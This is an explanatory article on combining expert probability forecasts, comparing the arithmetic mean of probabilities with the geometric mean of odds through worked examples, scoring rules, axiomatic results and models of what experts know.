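# Averaging expert forecasts: arithmetic and geometric means, and why a few quoted experts do not represent a field

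## What does it mean to pool forecasts?

Pooling forecasts means combining several people's forecasts of the same thing into one. Economists, meteorologists and public health officials all do this. Clemen (1989) reviewed the literature in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that pooling can make forecasts substantially more accurate, and that simple methods often perform reasonably well compared with complicated ones. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) found that there was still no consensus on the best method and that different fields use different names for the same arithmetic.

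The choice of pooling rule matters whenever someone reports what "the experts" expect. For example, many published dates for the arrival of advanced AI are single figures calculated from the answers of people who disagreed, sometimes by decades.

Pooling forecasts means combining them into one. If four experts give an event probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, most readers who want a single number would add up the four and divide by four. That is reasonable, but there is a serious alternative that uses odds instead of probabilities.

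### Probabilities, odds and log odds

A probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), or from 0% to 100%. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 4. Odds of o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o). An even chance has odds of 1, and odds have no upper limit. A probability of 99% is odds of 99, and 99.9% is odds of 999.

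Log odds are the logarithm of the odds (here the natural logarithm, ln). On this scale 50% is zero, and 10% and 90% are equally far from it on either side. The scale spreads small probabilities out much more than the ordinary scale does. Dividing the odds by ten lowers 50% to about 9% and 1% to about 0.1%. The first drop is about 41 percentage points and the second about 0.9, but they are the same size in log odds.

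One reason to use log odds is that they are the natural unit for the strength of evidence, as Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. In log odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, becomes addition. The new value is the old value plus a term for how strongly the evidence favours the event.

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
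|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.111 | −2.197 |
| B | 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
| C | 40% | 0.667 | −0.405 |
| D | 90% | 9 | +2.197 |

### The two averages

The arithmetic mean of probabilities adds the n probabilities and divides by n:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The arithmetic mean of the four experts' forecasts is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.425, or 42.5%. Academics call this method the linear opinion pool.

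The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Here the product is 0.111 × 0.429 × 0.667 × 9 = 0.286. Its fourth root is 0.731, which gives a probability of 0.731 / 1.731, or about 42.2%. Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging the log odds in the last column of the table. The four log odds add up to about −1.25, a quarter of that is −0.313, and odds with a logarithm of −0.313 are again 0.731. Academics call this method the logarithmic opinion pool. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) write that it and the linear pool are by far the two most studied methods.

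Both methods take an ordinary average and differ only in the scale they use. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) use earthquakes to illustrate why the scale matters. If the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale for severity were arbitrary, an average of several experts' estimates would have no meaning apart from the scale chosen. Temperature doesn't have this problem, because averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. Like the two earthquake scales, probability and log odds can give different averages, so the choice between them needs an argument.

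The median avoids most of this because it is the middle forecast when all of them are put in order, and the order is the same on either scale. Dietrich and List add that wild outliers don't change it. With an even number of forecasters there are two middle values, here 30% and 40%, and the usual convention is to take the point halfway between them, 35%. Halfway in log odds would be 34.8%, so the choice of scale still has an effect, but a harmless one. The drawback of this stability is that the median would stay at 35% whether expert D said 41% or 99.9%.

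The formulas so far count every expert equally, but experts can also be given different weights. A weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one person's forecast counts, and the weights add up to 1. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The unweighted arithmetic mean is 50%. If the third gets a weight of 1/5 because they do not work on polio directly, and the others get 2/5 each, multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives 46%. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives a probability of about 44%. Weights can also come from track records. In a method that McAndrew and colleagues credit to Roger Cooke, experts get more weight if their past distributions matched what happened, and no weight if they fall below a threshold.

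Some questions have more than two answers. Neyman has one forecaster give sun, cloud and rain 60%, 36% and 4%, and another give them 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. The geometric mean, outcome by outcome, is 15:3:2, which makes 75%, 15% and 10%. The arithmetic means are 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. (Forecasts of a date are a further case, since each forecaster then has a whole cumulative curve, a probability that the event has happened by each year.)

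### Why not take the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves?

Taking the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, rather than of the odds, gives a pooled forecast of about 32% for the four experts (the fourth root of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9).

The same experts give the event a 90%, 70%, 60% and 10% chance of not happening, and the geometric mean of those figures is about 44%. The event either happens or it does not, so the two pooled figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 76%. Worse, the pooled forecast now depends on how the question is worded. Someone who asks "will it happen?" gets 32%, while someone who asks "will it fail to happen?" gets 44%, which implies a 56% chance that it happens. Elkin and Pettigrew find the same problem in their epidemiologists' forecasts, where the two geometric means are 0.438 and 0.458.

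Scaling both numbers up by the same factor makes them add up to 100%. For the four experts, this gives 0.322 / (0.322 + 0.441) = 0.422, the same result as the geometric mean of odds. The two methods always agree because dividing one geometric mean by the other gives the geometric mean of the ratios, and those ratios are the odds. *Aggregating forecasts*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, at first presented the two methods as competing, and its author added a correction after a reader pointed out that they are equivalent after rescaling.

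### When the choice matters

The two means differ by only 0.3 percentage points in this example (42.5% and 42.2%) because the extreme forecasts, 10% and 90%, lie equally far from 50% and cancel out on either scale. If expert D had said 99.9% instead, the arithmetic mean would rise to 45%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise to 70%.

One way to estimate the typical gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds is to draw ten forecasts at random, pool them both ways, and repeat this 100,000 times. When the individual forecasts mostly lie between 10% and 90%, the gap is typically 0 to 3 percentage points. When they run from 0.7% to 99.2%, it goes up to about 18. These ranges leave out the most extreme tenth of cases, and a small panel that leans to one side can exceed them. For example, Neyman and Roughgarden describe a meteorologist whose three weather models give a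 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is just under 31%, a gap of more than four points, even though no forecast is outside the 10% to 90% range.

Percentage points can also mislead when the event is unlikely. *Average probabilities, not log odds* (Mennen, 2021) considers two experts who say 10% and 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) gives about 3.2%. The difference is only 2.3 points, but multiplying the first number by the cost of a disaster gives an expected loss 1.7 times as large. When forecasters disagree, the geometric mean of odds always gives a lower probability than the arithmetic mean if every forecast is below 50%, and a higher one if every forecast is above 50%.

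### Scoring a forecast

Comparing the methods requires a measure of error that can be applied once the outcome is known. The obvious measure, the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened, rewards exaggeration. In an example of Neyman's, a meteorologist announces a probability p of rain, then earns p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it does not. A meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 60% earns the most, on average, by announcing 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Two proper rules are used most often.

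The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The pooled forecast of 42.5% scores (1 − 0.425)² = 0.33 if the event happens and 0.425² = 0.18 if it does not. A reader who picked one of the four experts at random would score 0.42 on average if the event happened and 0.27 if it did not. The arithmetic mean does better by 0.09 either way, which is a reason to pool. This gain equals the variance of the forecasts, so there is always some gain when forecasters disagree.

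The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, lower is better, though some authors leave out the minus sign and treat the score as a reward. The 42.5% forecast scores −ln 0.425 = 0.86 if the event happens and −ln 0.575 = 0.55 if it does not. The two rules differ on confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 90% and is wrong has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score triples to 6.9, and at 100% the log score is infinite.

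A score reflects several qualities, including calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. They are underconfident if their forecasts are too close to 50%, for example, if 80% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Pooling calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one. McAndrew and colleagues report a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that the linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated because it is too spread out.

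### From an ox to an internet forum

People disagreed about which average to use before there was a theory of pooling. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards from a competition at a livestock show, where visitors had guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In the journal *Nature* he gave the median of the 787 guesses as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, figures that Dietrich and List (2014) repeat in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. A correspondent named Hooker had written in to ask for the mean, which was also 1,197 lb, though Galton never noticed that it matched the ox's weight exactly. In 1961 the statistician M. Stone proposed what he called an opinion pool, a weighted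 average of probability distributions, for a group that shares its goals but disagrees about the facts. Dietrich and List think the idea may go back to Laplace. The argument over averages resumed in September 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. One side, which Mennen opposed, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly for its record on resolved questions and partly for a property called external Bayesianity, under which it makes no difference whether a group pools before or after taking in shared evidence.

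### Describing a group and making a forecast

Galton and Hooker were addressing somewhat different questions. Galton defended the median as a fair way to count votes, since a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Hooker preferred the mean because it came closer to the weight of the ox, though one ox is not enough to show whether means are generally more accurate than medians.

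Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish between procedural and epistemic grounds for a pooling method. On procedural grounds, the pooled number should represent the members' opinions fairly, which may well require equal weights. On epistemic grounds, it should be accurate, so better-informed members should count for more. They think the linear pool can be justified only on procedural grounds, though the linear pool's defenders in the forum debate would dispute this.

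A fair summary of experts' forecasts can differ from the best forecast, even when nobody disputes the facts. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident of the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Any fair summary of the two lies between 96% and 97%. But the colleague's agreement seems to be a reason for the first doctor to become more confident, so the best forecast may well be above 97%.

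For the four experts, by contrast, 42% is a poor description of what they think. None of them believes it, since three give the event a lower probability and the fourth thinks it very likely. A policymaker who wants to know the state of opinion would learn more from the four numbers, or from their median and range. But someone setting an insurance premium on the event has to charge one price, so they need a single probability even if no expert holds it.

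## Which average follows from the rules a pooled forecast should obey?

Someone who needs a single probability can choose between the two means by comparing their past scores. They can also choose without any data, by listing the requirements a reasonable pooling rule should meet and finding out which rules meet them. Dietrich and List call this the axiomatic method. Its advantage is that people can judge a few simple requirements one at a time more easily than a whole formula.

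One such requirement is unanimity: if all the experts give the same forecast, the pooled forecast should match it. Both means satisfy this requirement, so it does not help in choosing between them. A second requirement, independence, leads to the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and a third, external Bayesianity, leads to the geometric mean of odds. When a question has three or more possible outcomes, no rule that respects unanimity and gives weight to more than one expert can satisfy both independence and external Bayesianity.

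### Independence and the arithmetic mean

Independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. If a panel forecasts snow, its members' opinions about hail should not affect the pooled probability of snow. Dietrich and List trace this rule to the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should come from its members' opinions on that issue. They also argue that the rule is practical, because it lets a panel split a large problem into small ones and pool one event at a time. They add that it prevents whoever sets the questions from changing the pooled probability of snow by adding or removing a question about hail.

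A related requirement, marginalization, is that merging outcomes before pooling must give the same answer as merging them afterwards. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for sun, cloud and rain, but a reader only wants to know whether it will be sunny. The reader could add cloud and rain together for each forecaster and then pool, or pool the three-way forecasts first and then add. McConway proved in 1981 that marginalization is equivalent to independence.

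In the previous section's weather example, one forecaster gave probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gave 75%, 5% and 20%. Merging cloud and rain into one outcome before pooling leaves the arithmetic mean for sun at 67.5% but lowers the geometric mean for sun from 75% to 68%.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that, with three or more outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that satisfy both independence and unanimity. Dietrich and List find this surprising because independence seems to allow almost any formula, and even a different formula for each event.

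The proof relies on the fact that probabilities add. Let A and B be two of three outcomes, only one of which can happen. The pooled probability of "A or B" has to equal the pooled probability of A plus the pooled probability of B. Under independence, each of these three figures comes from a formula applied to the experts' numbers for that event alone. Unanimity forces the formulas to be the same. If every expert gives B a probability of zero, then so does the pool, and "A or B" must get the same pooled probability as A, from the same numbers. Call the shared formula F, and let x and y be the lists of the experts' probabilities for A and for B. Then

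F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y)

for all such lists. The only formulas that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 multiply each expert's probability by a fixed weight and add up the results. Anything with a root or a logarithm in it fails.

The proof works only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are A and B, then "A or B" is certain, and additivity requires only that the two pooled probabilities sum to 100%. The geometric mean of odds meets that requirement, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for a yes-or-no question that stands alone. The theorem applies to questions with three or more answers, such as which of four candidates will win an election.

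Independence also has drawbacks. The weights have to be the same for every event, so a panel cannot give an ice specialist more weight on sea ice and an economist more weight on emissions. If it did, the pooled probabilities might be inconsistent with one another. Dietrich and List also find independence implausible for artificial combinations of events. They see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that combination, and not on their probabilities for snow and for wind.

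The arithmetic mean can also produce a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose two experts agree that two events are unrelated, but one gives each event a 20% chance and the other gives each an 80% chance. Their probabilities that both events happen are 4% and 64%, which average to 34%. But the pooled probability of each event is 50%, so if the events were unrelated, the probability of both would be 25%. The geometric mean, taken over the four possible combinations, gives 25%. This favours the geometric mean less than it seems to, because in other cases it also produces correlations that no expert believes in. Dietrich and List also doubt that a pooled forecast should preserve experts' agreement that events are unrelated when that agreement is accidental.

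### External Bayesianity and the geometric mean

External Bayesianity, which goes back to Madansky in 1964, requires that pooling forecasts before updating on shared evidence give the same result as pooling them afterwards. It applies when the experts all agree on how strongly the evidence favours the event.

For example, suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it will not. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by four. The first expert's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 30.8%, and the second's rise from 1 to 4, a probability of 80%.

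| | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast before the evidence | 30% | 25% |
| Pool first, then update | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| Update first, then pool | 55.4% | 57.1% |

With the geometric mean, the pooled odds go from 1/3 to 4/3 whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating on the evidence. With the arithmetic mean, the two orders give answers almost eight percentage points apart. The order doesn't affect the geometric mean because the evidence adds ln 4 to each expert's log odds, and therefore adds ln 4 to their average. This also holds with unequal weights, provided they sum to 1.

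Dietrich and List point out that if the order of pooling and receiving evidence affects the forecast, someone can manipulate the result. A chair who held the evidence could release it after the panel had pooled its forecasts to get a higher figure, or before to get a lower one. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend to groups a betting argument that philosophers usually apply to individuals. If a group does not revise its pooled probabilities by Bayes' rule, a bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that it considers fair but that lose it money whatever happens.

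In the example above, a group that uses the arithmetic mean would pay 63.2 cents, before the evidence arrives, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and is refunded if the evidence never appears. If the evidence appears, the members update and pool again, and the group now values the ticket at 55.4 cents. The bookmaker buys it back at that price and makes 7.8 cents. If the evidence doesn't appear, the bookmaker breaks even, so adding a small side bet that it won't appear guarantees a profit either way.

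Several theorems connect external Bayesianity to the geometric mean. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool, with weights that sum to 1, is the only externally Bayesian rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described every externally Bayesian rule, including some unusual ones in which an expert's weight depends on what the whole group has forecast. Dietrich and List thought the extra assumptions needed to exclude such rules were technical and not compelling in themselves, so they considered the case for the geometric mean less tidy than the case for the arithmetic mean.

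Earlier work had assumed that neither experts nor evidence ever rule an outcome out completely. *A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) drops this assumption and shows that weighted geometric means whose weights sum to 1 are then the only rules that satisfy external Bayesianity and two mild conditions. The first condition is that if every expert gives all outcomes equal probability, the pooled forecast does too. The second is that small changes in the experts' forecasts never make the pooled forecast jump. The theorem does not cover groups in which every outcome has at least one expert who calls it impossible. Dietrich writes that, for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating, the failure of the arithmetic mean is a "death penalty".

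But external Bayesianity only covers evidence that every expert receives. Suppose that only the 10% expert sees the evidence and moves to 30.8%, while the other stays at 50%. The geometric mean of odds is then 40%, whereas pooling first and then updating on the same evidence would give 57.1%. The evidence shifts the pooled log odds by only half as much as it should, because the expert who saw it has only half the weight.

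Dietrich shows that a group can handle private evidence properly by multiplying the experts' odds instead of averaging them, which gives each expert a weight of 1. But multiplying counts shared evidence once for every expert who saw it. No rule handles both properly, because the weights must sum to 1 for shared evidence and must each equal 1 for private evidence. So the argument for the geometric mean depends on whether the experts are expected to receive shared or private evidence.

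### Why no rule satisfies both requirements

When there are three or more outcomes, only weighted arithmetic means satisfy both independence and unanimity. So to prove the conflict, it is enough to show that a weighted arithmetic mean violates external Bayesianity whenever it gives weight to more than one expert.

If evidence is k times likelier when the event is going to happen, Bayes' rule turns a probability p into

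f(p) = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p)

For k = 4, this turns 10% into 30.8% and 50% into 80%, as before. When k is greater than 1, the graph of f bows upwards. Updating each expert's forecast and then taking the arithmetic mean gives a point on the straight line between the two experts' points on the curve. Taking the mean first and then updating gives the point on the curve directly above. In the example, the point on the line is 55.4% and the point on the curve is 63.2%. The line and the curve meet only at their ends, where one expert has all the weight, so the two results differ for any other choice of weights. The same reasoning works for any number of experts who disagree.

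Genest reported a conflict of this kind in the 1980s, in which the only consensus that met two intuitively appealing requirements ignored every opinion except one. *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) derives a hybrid that takes geometric means within each region where the experts' distributions overlap and then combines the regions arithmetically. This may well be useful for groups whose members' distributions barely overlap, and Kárný has echo chambers in mind. But like other elaborate formulas, the hybrid still has to give up at least one of the two requirements.

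### Three outcomes that add up to 97%

*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses an example of three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen, to show what the geometric mean loses by violating independence.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Log odds averaged separately for each event | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

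For event A, the odds are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their product is 1/9, the cube root of that is 0.481, and odds of 0.481 are a probability of 32.5%. The same goes for B and C, so the three pooled probabilities add up to about 97.4%, even though one of the events is certain to happen. At these prices, a bettor could spend 97.4 cents on three tickets, one for each event, and collect $1 from the winning ticket. The pool also gives two different probabilities for "A or B", 67.5% when it is calculated as the opposite of C and 65% when the figures for A and B are added.

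Several commenters on Mennen's post suggested a simple fix, normalizing over all the outcomes, as in the calculation that gave sun a 75% chance. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 31.5% for each event, and scaling raises each to 33.3%. One commenter argued that averaging log odds breaks no law of probability. On this view, the three figures have to add up to 100% only because we know that exactly one of the events will happen, and normalizing adds that knowledge to the pooled forecast.

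Mennen replied that the repair makes the pooled forecast depend on what else people ask the experts. The pool gives A 32.5% if people ask only about A, and 33.3% if they also ask about B and C, even though no expert has changed their mind about A. The difference is small here, but in the weather example the two results were 68% and 75%.

With geometric means, dividing up the alternatives to an event can raise the event's pooled probability but never lower it. In the weather example, the forecasters gave "cloud or rain" 40% and 25%, which have a geometric mean of 31.6%. Taken separately, cloud has a geometric mean of 13.4% and rain has 8.9%, for a total of about 22%. The total is lower because the forecasters disagreed much more about cloud and rain individually than about the two together, and disagreement lowers a geometric mean. Sun therefore gets a larger share of the total when cloud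 and rain are separated.

Mennen argues that the change can't be a response to evidence, because if the experts' views about B and C were evidence about A, they would sometimes lower the figure for A. An increase that someone can predict before hearing any answers is just an effect of the question's wording. This effect also leaves the pool open to manipulation, since a question writer could raise the figure for A by splitting the alternatives more finely.

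### Should it matter how people divide the outcomes?

Not everyone thinks this sensitivity is a fault. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2023), discuss two experts who forecast three outcomes. One gives them probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. A natural explanation is that one expert found strong evidence against the first outcome and the other against the second. If both are calibrated, nearly all the probability should go to the third. The geometric mean gives it 94.6%, while the arithmetic mean gives it about 50%.

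If someone merges the first two outcomes before pooling, both experts say 49.98% for the third outcome and 50.02% for "something else", so both means give 49.98% for the third outcome. The experts appear to agree completely because the merger hides that they ruled out different alternatives. For similar reasons, the statistician Dennis Lindley argued in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983) that marginalization is a flawed requirement, since merging outcomes before pooling throws away information. If pooling before the merger and pooling after it use different information, there is no reason to expect the same answer from both.

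This is a good objection when the experts' detailed forecasts reflect separate evidence, but the same numbers can arise in other ways. Two commentators who have read the same polls might agree that the favourite in an election has a 49.98% chance of winning, while one thinks the first challenger is hopeless and the other thinks the second is. The geometric mean still gives the favourite 94.6%, yet a difference of opinion about the challengers is a poor reason to treat the favourite as almost certain to win. Neither Mennen nor Lindley is right about every case, because the pooling rule uses only the numbers, and they don't show whether the disagreement comes from evidence or from guesswork.

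In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg define the geometric pool only relative to a partition, which is a way of dividing up the possibilities. Their discussion of coin tosses shows how much the choice of partition can matter, even when the experts have separate evidence and start from the same beliefs.

Pettigrew and Weisberg begin with an argument from Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020). Suppose a coin is tossed twice. You see that the first toss is heads, and a colleague sees that the second is tails. Together, your evidence shows that the sequence is heads then tails. If you each update on what you saw and then take the geometric mean over the four possible sequences, the pool gives that sequence 100%, because each of the others has a probability of zero from at least one of you. With the starting beliefs that Pettigrew and Weisberg use, the arithmetic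 mean gives it only a third and the other two thirds go to sequences that one of you has ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart show that in cases like this, the geometric mean always gives the same probabilities as updating on all the evidence, provided the experts began with the same probabilities.

Pettigrew and Weisberg accept the result but think it gives the geometric mean little support. Other rules, such as one based on harmonic means, also have this property. A colleague who tells you their probability for every possible sequence has also in effect told you what they saw, so it would be easier just to ask.

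More realistically, your colleague would share their beliefs about the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Suppose you see 70 heads in 100 tosses and your colleague sees 30 in another 100, for a total of 100 heads in 200 tosses. The geometric mean of your distributions over the possible biases is the same as if you had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. It is centered on the right proportion of heads, but it is wider than the evidence warrants because it reflects only half as many tosses. The arithmetic mean does worse, producing a distribution with two peaks, one for each person's sample, when the combined evidence points to a fair coin.

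So the geometric mean recovers all the evidence when people pool over sequences, but only half of it when two people pool over biases. This problem is more serious than the small discrepancy in Mennen's example. Someone who chooses the geometric mean still has to decide what to apply it to, and external Bayesianity does not help, because it holds over any partition for which the experts agree about the strength of the evidence.

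### What the evidence says about the experts

In the forum debate, Mennen also argued against external Bayesianity itself, on the grounds that we can learn from new evidence about the experts as well as the event. If one expert assigned the evidence a higher probability than another did, that expert has earned some credibility, and a pool that keeps their weights the same ignores this information.

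In the earlier example, suppose that the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it is not, which makes it four times as likely in the first case. The expert who gave the event a 10% chance should have given the evidence a 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% chance of appearing. The expert who said 50% should have given it a 50% chance. The evidence did appear, and the second expert should have given it almost twice the probability that the first did. If the two had equal weights before, their weights should now be about 34% and 66%, in proportion to these probabilities.

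With the new weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is 0.34 × 30.8% + 0.66 × 80%, or about 63.2%, the same as if the group had pooled first and then updated. The arithmetic mean gave two different answers only because the weights stayed equal when they should have changed. The geometric mean gives 57.1% in either order with fixed weights, but 65.4% with the new weights, so it loses its supposed advantage of giving the same answer in either order.

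This is consistent with the proof that the two requirements conflict, because that proof covers only rules that use the current forecasts and nothing else. The reweighted mean also uses a record of how well each expert predicted the evidence. But Mennen's objection considerably weakens the argument from bets, because a group that adjusts its weights this way can use the arithmetic mean and still revise its pooled forecast by Bayes' rule.

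The strength of the objection depends on what the weights mean. If each weight is the probability that the expert is the one with the right model, Bayes' rule requires the change from 50% to 34% and 66%, and the arithmetic mean is still the natural choice. If the weights reflect something more lasting, such as skill or experience, one piece of evidence should change them much less. The second expert here "predicted" the evidence better only because they thought the event more likely to begin with.

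### Each scoring rule has its own average

Another way to derive the two means starts from how people score forecasts instead of from requirements like independence. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions has a matching way to pool forecasts. The Brier score matches the arithmetic mean, and the log score matches the geometric mean of odds.

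They imagine someone who knows nothing about a subject but has to make a forecast about it, and who can consult several experts. This person could pick an expert at random and repeat what they say. The matching pool is the forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over this strategy, whichever way the event turns out.

In the earlier example, with experts at 10% and 50%, picking one at random gives an average Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and 0.09, which is better by 0.04 in both cases. Moving away from 30% improves one score and worsens the other. For example, a forecast of 35% is better than a random expert by about 0.11 if the event happens, but by less than 0.01 if it doesn't. So 30%, the arithmetic mean, gives the largest improvement that is guaranteed whether or not the event happens.

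Under the log score, picking a forecast at random gives an average of 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. The forecast that improves on both by the same amount is now 25%, the geometric mean of odds. It scores 1.386 and 0.288, better by about 0.11 in each case. A forecast of 30% also improves on both, but by only 0.04 if the event doesn't happen.

Each scoring rule sets a gap between a forecaster's score if the event happens and their score if it doesn't. The pool that matches the rule is the forecast whose gap equals the average of the experts' gaps. Under the Brier score, with signs set so that higher is better, a forecast of probability p has a gap of 2p − 1. This is linear in p, so averaging the gaps gives the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Under the log score, the gap is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log odds, so averaging the gaps gives the geometric mean of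 the odds. Other proper scoring rules have other gaps and therefore other averages.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* treats the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment about which differences between probabilities are important. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the log score but nearly the same under the Brier score. It would be odd to treat two forecasts as very different when scoring them and then ignore that difference when pooling them.

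The matching pools also make it easier to learn the experts' weights. When the pool matches the scoring rule, its score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. A simple procedure that adjusts the weights a little after each question can then approach the best fixed weights in hindsight. This guarantee requires a scoring rule that limits how bad a score can be, and the log score has no such limit. Neyman and Roughgarden later extended the guarantee to the log score and the geometric mean, assuming the experts are calibrated.

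The link between scores and pools does not settle which pool a forecaster should use. Beating a randomly chosen expert by the widest guaranteed margin is a cautious aim, and it does not depend on how likely the event is or what the experts know. A forecaster judged by the Brier score may still do better on average with the geometric mean of odds if the experts' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

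## How does the right average depend on what the experts know?

The same list of forecasts can call for different pooled forecasts depending on what the experts know, but the requirements and scoring rules discussed so far use only the numbers. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Each sees a flip of the chosen coin land heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads, so the odds that it was chosen rise from 1 to 2 and both forecasters say 2/3.

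If both experts watched the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3, because together they know no more than either knows alone. If they watched different flips, the odds double twice, from even to 4 to 1, and the right forecast is 4/5. You can't tell from the two reports which of these happened, and both means give 2/3 either way. Anyone who pools forecasts therefore has to make an assumption about how the experts' information overlaps.

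### One expert is right, and nobody knows which

Suppose one member of a panel understands the subject and the others are guessing, but nobody can tell who is who. The probability of the event is then each expert's forecast multiplied by the chance w that this expert is the one who understands, added up over the panel:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is a weighted arithmetic mean, which statisticians call a mixture, and it follows from the rules of probability. For the four experts who said 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, equal chances of 1/4 give the simple average, 42.5%. The same formula works for one person who has several models of a problem and thinks exactly one of them is roughly correct.

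*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this as its main positive argument for the arithmetic mean, and states the conditions it requires. The good expert's forecasts must be calibrated and use all the available information, and the other forecasts must add nothing useful. The person pooling must also have no idea who the good expert is, even after seeing the forecasts. If a competent person would be unlikely to forecast 90%, then expert D's weight should fall below 1/4, and the result is a weighted arithmetic mean.

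These are strong assumptions. On most panels several people know something, and the mixture loses whatever could be learned by combining their knowledge.

### Some experts have seen more of the same evidence

Experts often follow the same stream of news, some of them further than others. A commenter on Mennen's post simulated this. In the simulation, the probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up and down at random as evidence arrives. At the end, the event happens with whatever probability the process has reached. The process is a martingale, meaning that the best prediction of any later value is the current one. Each expert sees the probability once, at a random moment, and reports it without knowing how early or late that moment was.

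Each of these experts is calibrated because the probability they observe follows a martingale, and Mennen withdrew an earlier objection that they were overconfident. The ideal pooled forecast would match that of the expert who looked last, since that person has seen everything the others saw. Nobody knows who that is, but an extreme forecast probably came from a late look, because the probability needs time to get far from 50%. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it performed better across a wide range of settings. Its advantage grew as the process became more volatile.

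For example, suppose two experts forecast 60% and 95%. In this model, the expert who said 95% is at least 2.25 times as likely as the other to have looked last, where 2.25 is the ratio of 1/√(p(1 − p)) for the two forecasts. That expert should therefore get at least 69% of the weight, so the right pooled forecast is at least 84.2%. The arithmetic mean is 77.5%. The geometric mean of odds equals the lower bound of 84.2%, because for any two forecasts it is the same as an arithmetic mean with weights proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)).

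So there can be a good reason to prefer the geometric mean, as Mennen acknowledged. The commenter conceded that someone can always invent a toy model that favours a given method.

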